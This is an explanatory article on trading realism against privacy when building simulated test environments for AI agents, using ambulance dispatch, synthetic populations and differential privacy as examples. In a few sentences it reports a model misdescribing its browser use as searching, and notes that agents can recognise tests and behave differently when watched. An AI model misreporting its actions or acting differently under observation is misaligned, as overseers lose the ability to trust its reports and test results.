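# Realism and privacy in simulated test environments for AI agents

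## What test environments are built from, and whose data they use

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a language model, that can run programs, send messages, change records or control equipment as well as answer questions. Before an organisation lets an agent work in a real city or office, it can score the agent's actions in a test environment, which is a simulated or replayed setting. The more closely the setting resembles the real one, the more useful the score is. But much of that realism comes from records of real people, such as where they sleep, how they travel and what they write to each other, and protecting those people means removing or altering detail. Testers who work with movement data, census data, city sensors or conversation logs therefore have to trade realism against privacy.

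An ambulance-dispatch agent picks a vehicle for each emergency call and, between calls, may move idle vehicles to places where the next calls are likely. Testing how well it does this on live calls would be irresponsible. Emergency services are interested in AI but cautious. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, while the 740 professionals who responded thought it should start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation. In other city services too, most research on controlling urban systems with agents still relies on simulations, benchmark grids or offline data, according to Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space*.

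*A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues, 2026) simulates the ambulance service of Rieti, a mountainous Italian province of about 150,000 people. The model is meant to help human planners decide where to station vehicles, but a test environment for an agent would need much the same material. Its main source is a spreadsheet of 18,611 emergency calls from 2023. Each row gives the patient's address and coordinates, the type of location (a house, a street, an office), the suspected illness, the chosen hospital and the outcome, with a time stamp for nearly every step of the response.

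### What the copy needs

A call log would be enough for a simple test. An agent that has to anticipate demand, read traffic and talk to callers needs a more detailed simulated city, and each part of that city is built from somebody's records.

- People, with ages, households and illnesses. Census offices compile the tables from the answers of households, and health services hold the illnesses. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, a survey of language-model agents for cities, name ambulance routing among the tasks that often require mobility patterns, health records or financial data.
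- Homes and jobs, which determine where people are at three in the morning and at three in the afternoon. Census answers and building maps supply these. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *GenWorld*, for instance, assign artificial residents to individual buildings.
- Daily movement. The simulated travellers in *GTA* (2026) follow the answers that people gave to a national travel survey, Mobility in Germany 2017. Phone networks and GPS devices give finer detail. Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, used the network records of 58,502 phone users in Shanghai, and a week of GPS tracks and travel diaries from 3,337 volunteers in the Paris region.
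- Sensor readings, such as traffic counts, camera images and meter data. A city or a utility company owns the devices, but the readings describe drivers, passers-by and households.
- Messages and documents. Dispatching rules and hospital lists concern nobody in particular. Emergency calls, service requests and case notes come from callers and patients, often on the worst day of their year.

### Tested agents and simulated residents

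The literature uses "agent" for two different things. The tested agent is the system under evaluation, here the dispatcher. Simulated residents are the artificial people around it, who fall ill, drive to work and block the road. Fixed rules, statistics or a language model can control them. If a language model does, they may run on the same software as the dispatcher. In *DispatchMAS* (2025), language models play both the emergency caller and the dispatcher. When a tester evaluates the dispatcher, the caller is part of the environment.

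The distinction matters when something goes wrong. A dispatcher fails the test if it sends the wrong vehicle, but the test itself is flawed if the simulated caller describes a stroke in a way no frightened relative would. The language model that plays the residents can also change the results substantially. In one simulation cited by Dong and colleagues, an outcome ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% across models, even though the descriptions of the residents were identical. A tester who sees only the final score could easily misjudge whether the agent or the simulated people produced it.

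Personal data usually enters through the residents and their surroundings, but it can also reach the tested agent directly. *UrbanDS* (2026) contrasts older benchmarks such as CityBench and USTBench, where the testers prepare everything the agent will observe, with the newer UrbanDS-Bench, where the agent receives a question and a large pool of data and has to find the relevant datasets. If such a pool held call logs, the tested agent would read them, and so would any outside company that runs the agent.

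### Twins, populations, synthetic data and replays

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular place or system that is kept up to date with data from it. The Rieti simulation is only partly a digital twin. It represents a particular province in detail, but it uses records from one past year and has no live feed.

A synthetic population is a list of artificial people and households whose statistics match those of a real area. It might include an 81-year-old widow in a hill village where no such woman lives, as long as the number of elderly people listed as living alone there is about right. A separate model is needed to simulate events, such as when the widow goes out and when she falls.

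Synthetic data is a broad term for artificial records made to resemble real ones, such as trips, tables, logs and conversations. These records can still expose private information, because the generator may have worked from real people's records and kept too much of them. *CityBehavEx* (2026), a simulator that can run 100,000 residents for 75 days, comes with a public synthetic sample so that others can try it without proprietary data. That sample derives from a dataset of real people's movements in Japan. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats quality and privacy as separate things to check. Its overview of metrics includes privacy measures for tables and for graphs and logs, but none for data about agents and digital twins, the kind most relevant to simulated test environments.

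Some test environments replay records of real events but let a new decision-maker choose what to do. A tester could run last year's emergency calls in their original order and let a new dispatcher choose the vehicles. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this for chatbots by taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the older model's reply and having an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve models, after software had removed identifying information. For coding agents, it used 120,000 of its own employees' work sessions, and a second language model imitated the files and web services that the agent would otherwise have touched.

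These kinds mix freely. One ambulance test could combine a twin of the road network, a synthetic population and a replay of real calls.

### From source data to the decision to deploy

Source data about people is converted into protected data, which is then used to build a test environment. The agent's score in that environment informs the decision to deploy it. Detail can be lost at every step, and only some of that loss is related to privacy.

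A survey by Han and colleagues proposes but does not implement a design for urban benchmarks. The design is based on a digital twin of a city, with traffic, infrastructure, zoning rules, models of citizens' behaviour and simulated sensor feeds. A task generator sets the agent problems, such as redeploying ambulances. The agent receives maps, time series, trajectories, images and written instructions, which the environment deliberately degrades with noise, delays and gaps. It can use traffic simulators and weather and routing services, and it must explain itself to simulated citizens and planners. The benchmark scores how the agent reads its inputs, plans, acts and adjusts after feedback. Extra scenarios cover disasters, fairness between districts, conflicting goals and overlapping regulations. The design does not list privacy among the things to build or score, although the survey discusses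 it at length as a problem for agents in use.

If a city built this benchmark and ran the ambulance task, its source data would have gaps even before anyone applied privacy protections. Han and colleagues point out that affluent districts may generate more ride-hailing data and civic feedback than poor or linguistically isolated ones, so the digital twin would underrepresent parts of the city.

The holder of the records may then protect the people in them by stripping names, coarsening locations, leaving out groups of people or adding random noise. The standard formal method for adding noise is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what is released. In the Paris data that Santos and colleagues used, each trip starts and ends at the centre of a small map cell instead of at an exact address. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release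 by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replays, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their chat data leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, employees' traffic and, for technical reasons, every conversation with a file attached. Their results apply best to the conversations that remain, so a model that misbehaves mainly when it reads attachments would look safer in this test than it is.

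De Santis and colleagues simplified the environment further by dividing the Rieti area into 446 squares of roughly 10 square kilometres, dropping those with no calls in 2023 and representing each of the others by a single point. This left 272 possible locations for simulated patients. They did this to keep the model manageable and because single squares had too few calls for reliable statistics. The effect is still much like that of a privacy measure, since no simulated call can come from a square that had no calls in 2023. But it protects people less than it seems to, because each point is the location of a real call, the one nearest the centre of the square.

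OpenAI's replays show how much can be lost at this link. One GPT-5-series model repeatedly used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For a later model, GPT-5.4, the replay forecast 1.7 such cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the underestimate mainly to differences between the replay set-up and the live system. Weaker privacy protection for the conversations would therefore probably not have made the forecast much more accurate.

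The results are then reduced to a score, such as the share of urgent calls that ambulances reach within a time limit. In the Rieti simulation, ambulances reached 66.7% of urgent calls within 20 minutes, against 61.6% in reality, and 86.0% within 30 minutes, against 86.4%. The simulation is thus too optimistic about fast responses, where minutes count most for a patient with cardiac arrest. De Santis and colleagues regard differences of this size as normal for such models, which seems fair for their purpose. When the simulation is used to choose between two dispatching agents, the better one still wins if the error favours both equally, but if one benefits more from the simulated city's quick short trips, a five-point error could reverse the order.

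Finally, someone decides whether to deploy the agent based on its score in a simulation of last year's city. In OpenAI's procedure, the company also measures the same behaviours in real user traffic after release and compares them with the forecast. The urban proposal has no such step, and without one, an ambulance service would have trouble telling whether the lost detail had mattered.

### Why not invent everything, or use the raw records

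A fully invented city would be the simplest to build and would need no real people's data, but its residents may travel at the wrong times. Santos and colleagues tested how realistic the daily routines written by language models are, using two simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim. For the Paris region, they gave the simulated residents the home and work areas of about 500 real people and let the software generate the rest of the week. The resulting days looked sensible individually. Taken together, AgentSociety's residents visited roughly the right districts, but the busiest time in a district was often three to twelve hours off. An agent dispatching vehicles could therefore score well in the simulation while stationing them at the wrong times of day.

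The experiment used a fairly small language model from 2024, and part of the error came from how the software picked destinations, so newer systems may do better. But finding the error required data on real people's movements, and showing that a newer system had fixed it would require such data again. Even a simulation of an invented city needs real data to be checked against. *CityReal* (2026), which presents another such simulator, recommends using artificial residents to complement empirical studies and the participation of real residents, not to replace them.

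Invented material also has a weakness specific to testing AI, because the agent may recognise it. If an agent behaves well because it has spotted the test, the result is little evidence of how it will behave outside the test. When OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from a test, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It did the same for almost 100% of those from conventional test sets, which consist mostly of artificial examples.

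Raw records would solve most of this, but they would expose the people in them. A row in the Rieti spreadsheet shows that an ambulance came to a certain address on a certain night, and for what suspected illness. A neighbour could identify the patient without a name. Testing exposes such rows to the environment's developers, the agent's supplier and perhaps outside auditors, none of whom had any part in the patient's care. The agent itself may spread the data further because, as Han and colleagues note, even a routing decision can reveal personal information, and datasets that are anonymous on their own can identify people when combined.

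Testers also cannot assume that callers would agree to the use of their calls, and people who ring for an ambulance are in no position to negotiate over what happens to the recording. Seattle's fire department had analysed medical emergency calls with AI for more than two years before the practice became public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The report raised questions about privacy and oversight.

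## What it means for a test environment to be realistic

How much privacy protection harms a test depends on which kind of realism it takes away. "Realistic" can mean at least five things.

- Validity: each item makes sense on its own. No four-year-old is a widow, and no ambulance arrives before the call.
- Matching single statistics: totals, averages and distributions agree with the real ones when a tester checks them one at a time.
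- Matching relations: characteristics go together as often as they do in reality.
- Matching individual histories: each simulated person's sequence of places, actions or messages resembles a real person's sequence, over a day or over months.
- Decision fidelity: the scores, rankings or failure rates that a tester finds in the environment hold in real use.

### A town of 100 residents

Suppose a town has 100 residents, of whom 50 are old, 50 have no car, and 40 are both old and without a car. When a flood threatens, an agent has to book seats in vehicles that pick up old people without cars from their homes. To protect its residents' privacy, the town releases only the total number of old people and the total number of people without cars. A developer builds a simulated copy of the town from these totals and treats age and car ownership as independent, so 25 old people in the copy have no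 car, instead of 40.

| Residents | Real town | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Old, no car | 40 | 25 |
| Old, car | 10 | 25 |
| Younger, no car | 10 | 25 |
| Younger, car | 40 | 25 |

Every resident of the copy is plausible and both totals are exact, but an agent tuned on it provides only 25 places, which would leave 15 people behind in the real town. Testing in the copy would not catch the mistake, because an agent that provides the 40 places needed would look wasteful there.

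The developer cannot detect the error from the totals either, since they are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 50 old people without cars. The developer needs information about how age and car ownership are related, such as a table of car ownership by age, or a sample of real households that iterative proportional fitting can rescale to match the totals.

The same copy is good enough for a different decision. If the agent only has to order ordinary bus seats for everyone without a car, it needs 50 in both the copy and the real town.

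A simulated copy that gets the 40 old people right may still not be realistic enough. Suppose 12 of them spend every Tuesday at a day centre. The copy could send 12 old people there each Tuesday but pick different ones every week, and the head count for each place and hour would still match. An agent that learns from past weeks which homes are empty on Tuesdays would find no such pattern in the copy, so the test would underrate the agent.

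### Plausible items and real patterns

A test environment should at least be valid, but those run by language models are not always. *OccuBench* (2026) is a benchmark of professional tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's environment. The paper describes a hospital triage task that an agent passed with one model as the simulator and failed with another, which had invented rooms. In a different task, the simulator left a database specialist off the staff roster, which made the correct action impossible. Santos and colleagues found a similar fault in the city simulator AgentSociety, where a hungry resident could set off for any place on the map, even one that was far away or served no food.

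Valid items can still make a poor test. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had a language model write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks. After much refinement of the instructions, 72.8% of the questions for one benchmark and 88.7% for the other were valid. The model also made small changes to passages and questions, each meant to test a specific reasoning skill. Researchers who compared these edits with human ones generally thought the model's followed the guidelines better. But the AI systems being tested scored higher on the model's edits than on the human ones, and they ranked in a different order.

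A simulation can match real data on one statistic and still differ on others. LaRock, Zhang and Hackl (2026), in *Do simulated agents move like people?*, compared 50,661 real journeys in the Paris region with 53,716 from a detailed traffic simulation. The two sets look much alike on a map of road use. But the median real journey passed through 51 points of the road network, compared with 39 for the median simulated one, and 93 real journeys were longer, by this count, than any in the simulation. Real travellers also covered more of the network, and their next turn was harder to predict. LaRock and colleagues say these differences may make the simulation less useful for disaster response, which depends on uncommon journeys. They compared only single trips, so their results don't show how well the simulation reproduces a person's week.

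According to the review *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation* (2026), methods that produce convincing movement tracks for individuals may get city-wide flows wrong, while methods that start from the flows may give little evidence that any one person's day is plausible. Developers often optimise tracks and flows separately.

Some synthetic datasets leave out part of people's histories on purpose. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Dataset of Individual Daily Trajectories for City-Scale Mobility Analytics* (2025) presents artificial residents of central Tokyo and Fukuoka Prefecture whose movements reproduce the flows between districts, the frequency of visits and the time people spend staying and travelling, but not the day-to-day fluctuations. This seems fine for sizing a bus fleet for an average day, but it would be a bad way to test how an agent copes with an unusual day.

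### Why decision fidelity is the goal

A tester wants to choose between agents, to know whether one of them is good enough, or to find out how it fails. An environment is a good test if the tester can use it to answer these questions correctly, even if its residents are crude. A test that gives wrong answers is probably more dangerous when its residents are lifelike, because people will believe the results.

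Roboticists have measured how well simulators predict real performance for years, since they can run the same task in a simulator and on a real machine. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) introduced a coefficient for the correlation between the two sets of scores. If it is low, researchers cannot use the simulator to choose between models, because a model that scores higher in simulation may perform worse in reality.

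A more recent study, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), ran five robot-control models on matched tabletop tasks in three simulators and on real hardware. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.) In the simulator with the highest correlation, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, as they did in reality, whereas in another simulator changes of layout appeared far more damaging. These figures are rough because the study used only five models and five real attempts per condition. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) gives correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 for nine robot models.

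Rankings should be easier to preserve than scores, since an error that affects all agents equally doesn't change their order. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to predict agents' results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. With the best selection methods, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under every evaluation procedure. The share of variance in scores that the predictions explained fell much further, from 0.90 to 0.54 in the worst case. Because the subset and the full set came from the same benchmark, the result shows only that a tester can leave tasks out, which is a much milder change than replacing real data with artificial data.

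*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) calls the correlation between an agent's rank in a test and its rank outside it "predictive validity". It cites a competition for industrial-maintenance agents in which the public ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well for planning (0.69) but not at all for execution (−0.13). The execution figure is based on only 13 teams, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately positive to strongly negative.

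Making simulated people more lifelike does not reliably bring an agent's test results closer to its results with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer, a part normally given to a language model, in 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered all the details and seldom lost their temper. The researchers then instructed one simulator to act more like the people they had observed. Some features of its behaviour became more like theirs, but the average gap between simulated and real success rates, measured over groups of tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 0.18 to 0.29 in this small experiment of 50 tasks.

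A tester also cannot correct the simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated customers understated an agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. The average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

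Measuring decision fidelity requires results from real use, which nobody has before the agent is deployed. The other kinds of realism matter because they provide indirect evidence of decision fidelity. How good that evidence is depends on the decision.

### Do stress tests need realism?

One could object that safety tests should not be realistic, because a faithful copy of an ordinary year contains few floods and an agent can pass without facing a deadly one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes choosing test cases by weighing both how often a situation arises in practice and how serious a failure in it would be.

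This is a good argument against copying the frequencies of everyday life, but decision fidelity requires only a way to estimate the real failure rate from the test result. The standard method is importance sampling, in which the tester makes rare cases more common and then gives each one less weight. Suppose floods occur on one day in 1,000, half of the simulated days have a flood, and the agent fails on 20% of flood days and 0.1% of ordinary days. The raw failure rate in the test is about 10%. Weighting each kind of day by its real frequency gives 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied such methods to self-driving cars, defining risk as the probability of a dangerous situation under standard traffic conditions.

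The weights usually come from real data, and reweighting cannot make up for inputs that the test leaves out. If a rare kind of input occurs in real use but not in the test, forecasts of the worst behaviour tend to be too low, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). Ordinary test sets have the same problem, and Williams and colleagues consider most pre-release tests too unrepresentative to show how often a model will misbehave in use.

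A tester who only wants to know whether an agent can fail doesn't need weights and can use an invented flood, but the town it strikes still has to be believable. In the copy with 25 old people without cars, even the most violent flood would not expose the missing 15 places.

### Measuring artificial data for agent tests

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi et al., 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure several of these kinds of realism together. Its framework is for an organisation that has records of an agent at work but cannot use them for testing, perhaps because they contain customers' emails or travel details, and wants to use artificial records instead. Each record contains the user's instructions, the agent's replies, its tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search or a booking) and the final output. The framework sorts its measures into validity, fidelity and diversity.

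| Measure | What it captures | Needs real data? |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | Share of records whose tool calls or output accomplish the instruction | No |
| Attribute match | Differences in single features, such as text length or the city in question | Yes |
| Key node dependency | Differences in how closely successive instructions and replies relate | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour precision and recall | Share of artificial records close in meaning to a real one, and the reverse | Yes |
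| Fréchet distance | Overall difference in meaning between the two sets of texts | Yes |
| Tool-usage match | Differences in how often each tool occurs | Yes |
| Tool-call number match | Differences in the number of calls per record | Yes |
| k-step planning | Differences in which tool follows a given series of k − 1 tools | Yes |
| Task difficulty difference | Gap in agents' success rates, averaged over agents | Yes |
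| Ranking divergence | Rank correlation between agents' results on the two sets | Yes |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different records, from 1 (all identical) upwards | No |
| Attribute diversity | How evenly records spread over chosen categories | No |

Tool-usage match compares how often each tool is called, while k-step planning compares the order of the calls, much like the totals and the relation in the town example. Suppose a dispatcher in the real records always checks for free vehicles after locating the caller, but in the artificial records does so only 60% of the time and otherwise rings a hospital first. If the total number of calls to each tool is the same, tool-usage match is 0, a perfect score. Two-step planning compares which tool comes next after each tool. After "locate the caller" the difference is 0.4, because 40% of the next steps would have to change to match the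 real records. The measure adds up these differences, giving more weight to sequences that are common in the real records.

Task difficulty difference and ranking divergence come closest to measuring decision fidelity. The name "ranking divergence" is misleading, because a higher value is better and 1 means that the agents keep their order.

Wang and colleagues tried the measures on three public benchmarks, which stood in for private data. T1 supplied 225 conversations about tourist attractions, BFCL 200 multi-step tasks such as file operations and travel booking, and ACP 260 yes-or-no questions about planning. They then damaged the data in controlled ways:

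- They masked a share of the text in the instructions and let a language model fill the gaps.
- They replaced a growing share of the records with duplicates of a single one.
- They had a model write new instructions from between zero and five examples.
- They swapped correct tool calls or outputs for wrong ones.

They also generated records with NeMo, a commercial tool from NVIDIA.

The measures mostly responded as they should. Validity fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and duplicates reduced diversity. Masking made the records less faithful but more diverse. With 90% of the text masked in T1, the Vendi score of the instructions rose from 9.8 to 25.0, while the share of outputs close to a real one fell from 100% to 24%. High diversity can therefore mean that the data have become less realistic.

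At that same level of masking, the three test agents kept their ranking, even though three-step planning had drifted by 0.135 and success rates had shifted by 16 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues explain that stronger models still beat weaker ones when the pattern of tool calls changes. If this held generally, testers could use heavily altered data to choose between agents, which would be very good for privacy.

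The evidence for it is thin. Three agents can finish in only six orders, so a random ordering has a one-in-six chance of matching the real one. The agents ran on small models with roughly one, four and eight billion parameters, which are easier to tell apart than two leading systems with nearly equal scores. The largest had also written the reference answers for the altered data, so it was graded against its own answers. Even on T1, the rank correlation fell to 0.5 with 70% and with 100% of the text masked, meaning that two neighbouring agents swapped places. It was 0.5 on BFCL from the lightest masking onwards, and never above 0.5 on ACP, even with nothing masked.

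An artificial test can also rank agents correctly while getting their scores badly wrong. When the artificial version of ACP consisted of one question repeated 260 times, the ranking was perfect, but the success rates were off by 45.5 points on average. In one set of NeMo records, an agent that succeeded on 96% of the real tasks succeeded on only 30% of the artificial ones. The ACP error might not matter to a tester choosing between agents, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether an agent is good enough to deploy.

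All of these tests used fixed records. The agents predicted the next step in a conversation that had already taken place, and no simulated customer or vehicle reacted to their actions. Masking resembles redaction, but none of the alterations was a formal privacy method, so the numbers do not measure how much a given level of protection reduces accuracy.

In a case study of how a data holder might use the framework, Wang and colleagues removed from T1 most of the conversations about half of the attraction types, including sport and culture. They then tried several methods of restoring the balance and averaged the measures into three scores, where 1 is best.

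| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Relabelled | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Relabelling only swapped keywords. A request for art in Canada became a request for sport, but the reply still asked whether the user preferred museums or concerts. The two smaller models wrote coherent conversations that were less like the real ones. GPT-4o-mini did well on all three scores and nearly restored the diversity of the full data (0.72). The skewed data have perfect fidelity, apparently because they were compared with themselves. A faithful copy of a biased sample would also score well, so high fidelity indicates realism only if the real data are representative.

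A tester who sees only the artificial records can compute the validity rate, the Vendi score and attribute diversity. The other measures, including the two closest to decision fidelity, require the real records. The data holder could compute them and share the results, but without those results a tester can easily prefer the wrong data. In the flood example, every resident of the faulty copy is valid, and the copy's attribute diversity over the four groups is 1.39, the highest possible value, compared with 1.19 for the real town.

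## What privacy protection promises and what it costs in accuracy

In the flood example, the town withheld the one number the agent needed, but this did not guarantee anyone's privacy. Someone who knew the ages of 99 residents could still use the published total of old people to work out whether the last resident was old. Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of privacy, which differ on whether a data holder should worry about someone who knows that much. The stricter definitions usually reduce accuracy more.

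### Removing names and blurring details

Pseudonymisation means deleting names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers, or replacing them with random codes. It does not guarantee anonymity, because the remaining details may fit only one person. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset by matching his date of birth, sex and postal code with the voter register. *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, lists similar attacks on records of taxi rides and bike-sharing trips, and on location data from the dating app Grindr.

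Unicity measures how exposed such records are. It is the share of people who can be singled out by a given number of points chosen at random from their records. In one dataset of the movements of 1.5 million people, four points were enough to single out 95%. Low unicity does not guarantee safety, because the measure covers only attackers who know exact points. Other attackers can recognise a person's habits, such as the journey between home and work, in data from a different month. Removing the real places and dates may not protect people enough either, as an attack on movement records from Nagoya showed.

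A dataset is *k*-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. Quasi-identifiers are details an outsider might know, such as age, sex and district. To reach *k* = 5, a data holder replaces ages with age ranges, merges districts and deletes records that still match too few others. An outsider looking for an 81-year-old widow's ambulance call then finds at least five matching records.

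But *k*-anonymity does not hide what the five have in common. If all of them had strokes, the outsider learns that she had one. The protection may also fail if the data are released twice. If one version groups the widow with four neighbours, another groups her with four women of her age, and stroke is the only illness that occurs in both groups, the outsider learns that she had a stroke, even though each version is 5-anonymous. The protection also depends on guessing correctly what outsiders know. For detailed records, guessing cautiously means treating a large number of details as quasi-identifiers. A week of hourly locations has 168, and Gadotti and colleagues cite work showing that data lose much of their usefulness with as few as 10 to 15, even at *k* = 2.

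Another approach is to test the data by attacking it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a particular person's record was in the source data. Membership alone is sensitive if the source is, say, a register of overdoses. Researchers often report the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

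A failed attack does not prove that a better one would also fail. An attack with a low average success rate can still identify a few people with confidence. A correct guess about a person is not always a leak either, because the attacker may have learned how people in general behave. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, a government guide, therefore recommends withholding some real records from the generator of the synthetic data to serve as a control group. People's own data has leaked only if an attack works better on those in the source data than on the control group.

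### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a property of the method that produces a release, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's records. A randomised method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

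P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, one person's data can make an output at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it would otherwise be. If ε were 0 instead, the output would not depend on anyone's data, so it would be useless. The exact totals in the flood example don't satisfy the inequality for any ε when δ = 0, because adding a resident makes the old total impossible. A useful method must be randomised to satisfy the inequality.

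The term δ permits rare exceptions, which lets data holders use kinds of noise that work better for some purposes. It must be tiny, because a method that published each person's complete record with probability δ would satisfy the inequality even with ε = 0. With δ = 0.001 and 100,000 people, that method would expose about 100 of them.

When δ = 0, ε limits how certain an attacker can become that a particular person is in the data. If the attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the person is there, they can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain after seeing the release, according to Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*. This limit is 73% for ε = 1 and over 99.99% for ε = 10. An attacker who starts with a suspicion of one in 1,000 can reach at most 0.3% with ε = 1, but 96% with ε = 10.

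To achieve this for counts, the data holder can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one person can change the published numbers, added up over the whole table. If a person can contribute at most 10 trips to a table of flows between districts, the sensitivity is 10. With ε = 1, the scale is also 10, and the standard deviation of the noise in each count is √2 × 10, or about 14 trips.

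| ε | Highest certainty from even odds | Standard deviation of the noise, in trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 141 |
| 1 | 73% | 14 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.4 |

When the true flow is 4,000 trips, noise with a standard deviation of 14 leaves the published number within 1% of the true one about 98% of the time. When the true flow is 4 trips, the same noise makes the published number useless, and about a third of the time it will be below zero. An agent that learned from this table where to send buses would serve the main routes well, but its decisions about the hill villages would be nearly random.

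The guarantee in the last row of the table is weak on paper, since 99.995% is almost certainty. Gadotti and colleagues cite an argument that safe values of ε should not exceed about 1.1, which corresponds to 75%. Most real uses exceed that, with values from 2 to 28.8. This isn't necessarily reckless, because the limit applies to an attacker who knows the whole dataset except for the one fact in question, and real attackers know much less. The mathematical analysis may also overstate how much a method leaks. In several experiments, differential privacy with a large ε still stopped known attacks. But Gadotti and a different group of colleagues found that Apple's system, which uses differential privacy on its customers' devices, could reveal a user's political leanings. With a large ε, a data holder has to test the release against attacks, as with the older methods.

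Even with a small ε, differential privacy does not keep general facts secret. If a release shows that old people in hill villages wait 40 minutes for an ambulance, an insurer can draw conclusions about an elderly widow there, whether or not her record was in the data. Differential privacy also does not necessarily protect the original records from hackers, a hazard listed in slides on the *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* from NIST, the US standards agency.

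### One trip, one person, one year

The noise in the example is large because it hides all 10 of a person's trips. The data holder could instead hide only single trips, which lowers the sensitivity to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.4. The release would then have ε = 1 for each trip but up to ε = 10 for each person. An attacker could not tell with confidence whether somebody went to the clinic on Tuesday, but might still work out whose habits are in the data. The data holder could truthfully describe either version as "differentially private with ε = 1".

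A dispute about Google Maps data concerned this difference. Google provided weekly counts of trips between map cells, based on 300 million users, for a study of cities. It added Laplace noise with ε = 0.66, and the study stated that an attacker guessing whether someone was in the dataset could do at most 16 percentage points better than chance. Houssiau and colleagues objected that this limit holds only for a person who makes a single trip. One of them had made 32 different trips in a week, which would have let an attacker reach 95.4% certainty. Someone who made 70 trips a week would have a total ε of 46.2 for one week and about 2,400 for the year of data.

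Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) replied to this critique that they had meant to protect only the fact that someone went from A to B in a given week, and agreed that they should have been more specific. They also called an attacker with perfect knowledge of everyone else's data unrealistic. That is a reasonable argument about practical risk, but the 16% claim was about exactly that kind of attacker.

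The yearly figure is so high because privacy losses add up. If a city publishes a table with ε = 1 every week, the total for a year can reach 52. To keep the total at 1, the city would have to use ε = 1/52 each week, which would raise the standard deviation from 14 trips to 735. Even the flow of 4,000 trips would then typically be off by more than a tenth. More sophisticated accounting gives lower totals in return for a larger δ, but in the Google case Houssiau and colleagues found that the δ required would make the guarantee meaningless. This problem affects digital twins most, because they constantly need fresh data. Once data has been released, however, testers can run any number of agents on it without further privacy loss, as long as nobody goes back to the source data.

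In the central form of differential privacy, described so far, people must trust a data holder who sees their real records and adds the noise. In the local form, each person's device adds noise before sending anything. Suppose a city asks 100,000 people whether they drove to work, with ε = 1. With central protection, the noise on the total has a standard deviation of 1.4 people. With local protection, each phone could send the true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. The city can correct for the known share of false answers, but its estimate will still have a standard deviation of about 300 people. Local protection is therefore accurate enough to measure commuting across the whole city, but too inaccurate to be useful for a single street.

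### Why accuracy and privacy conflict

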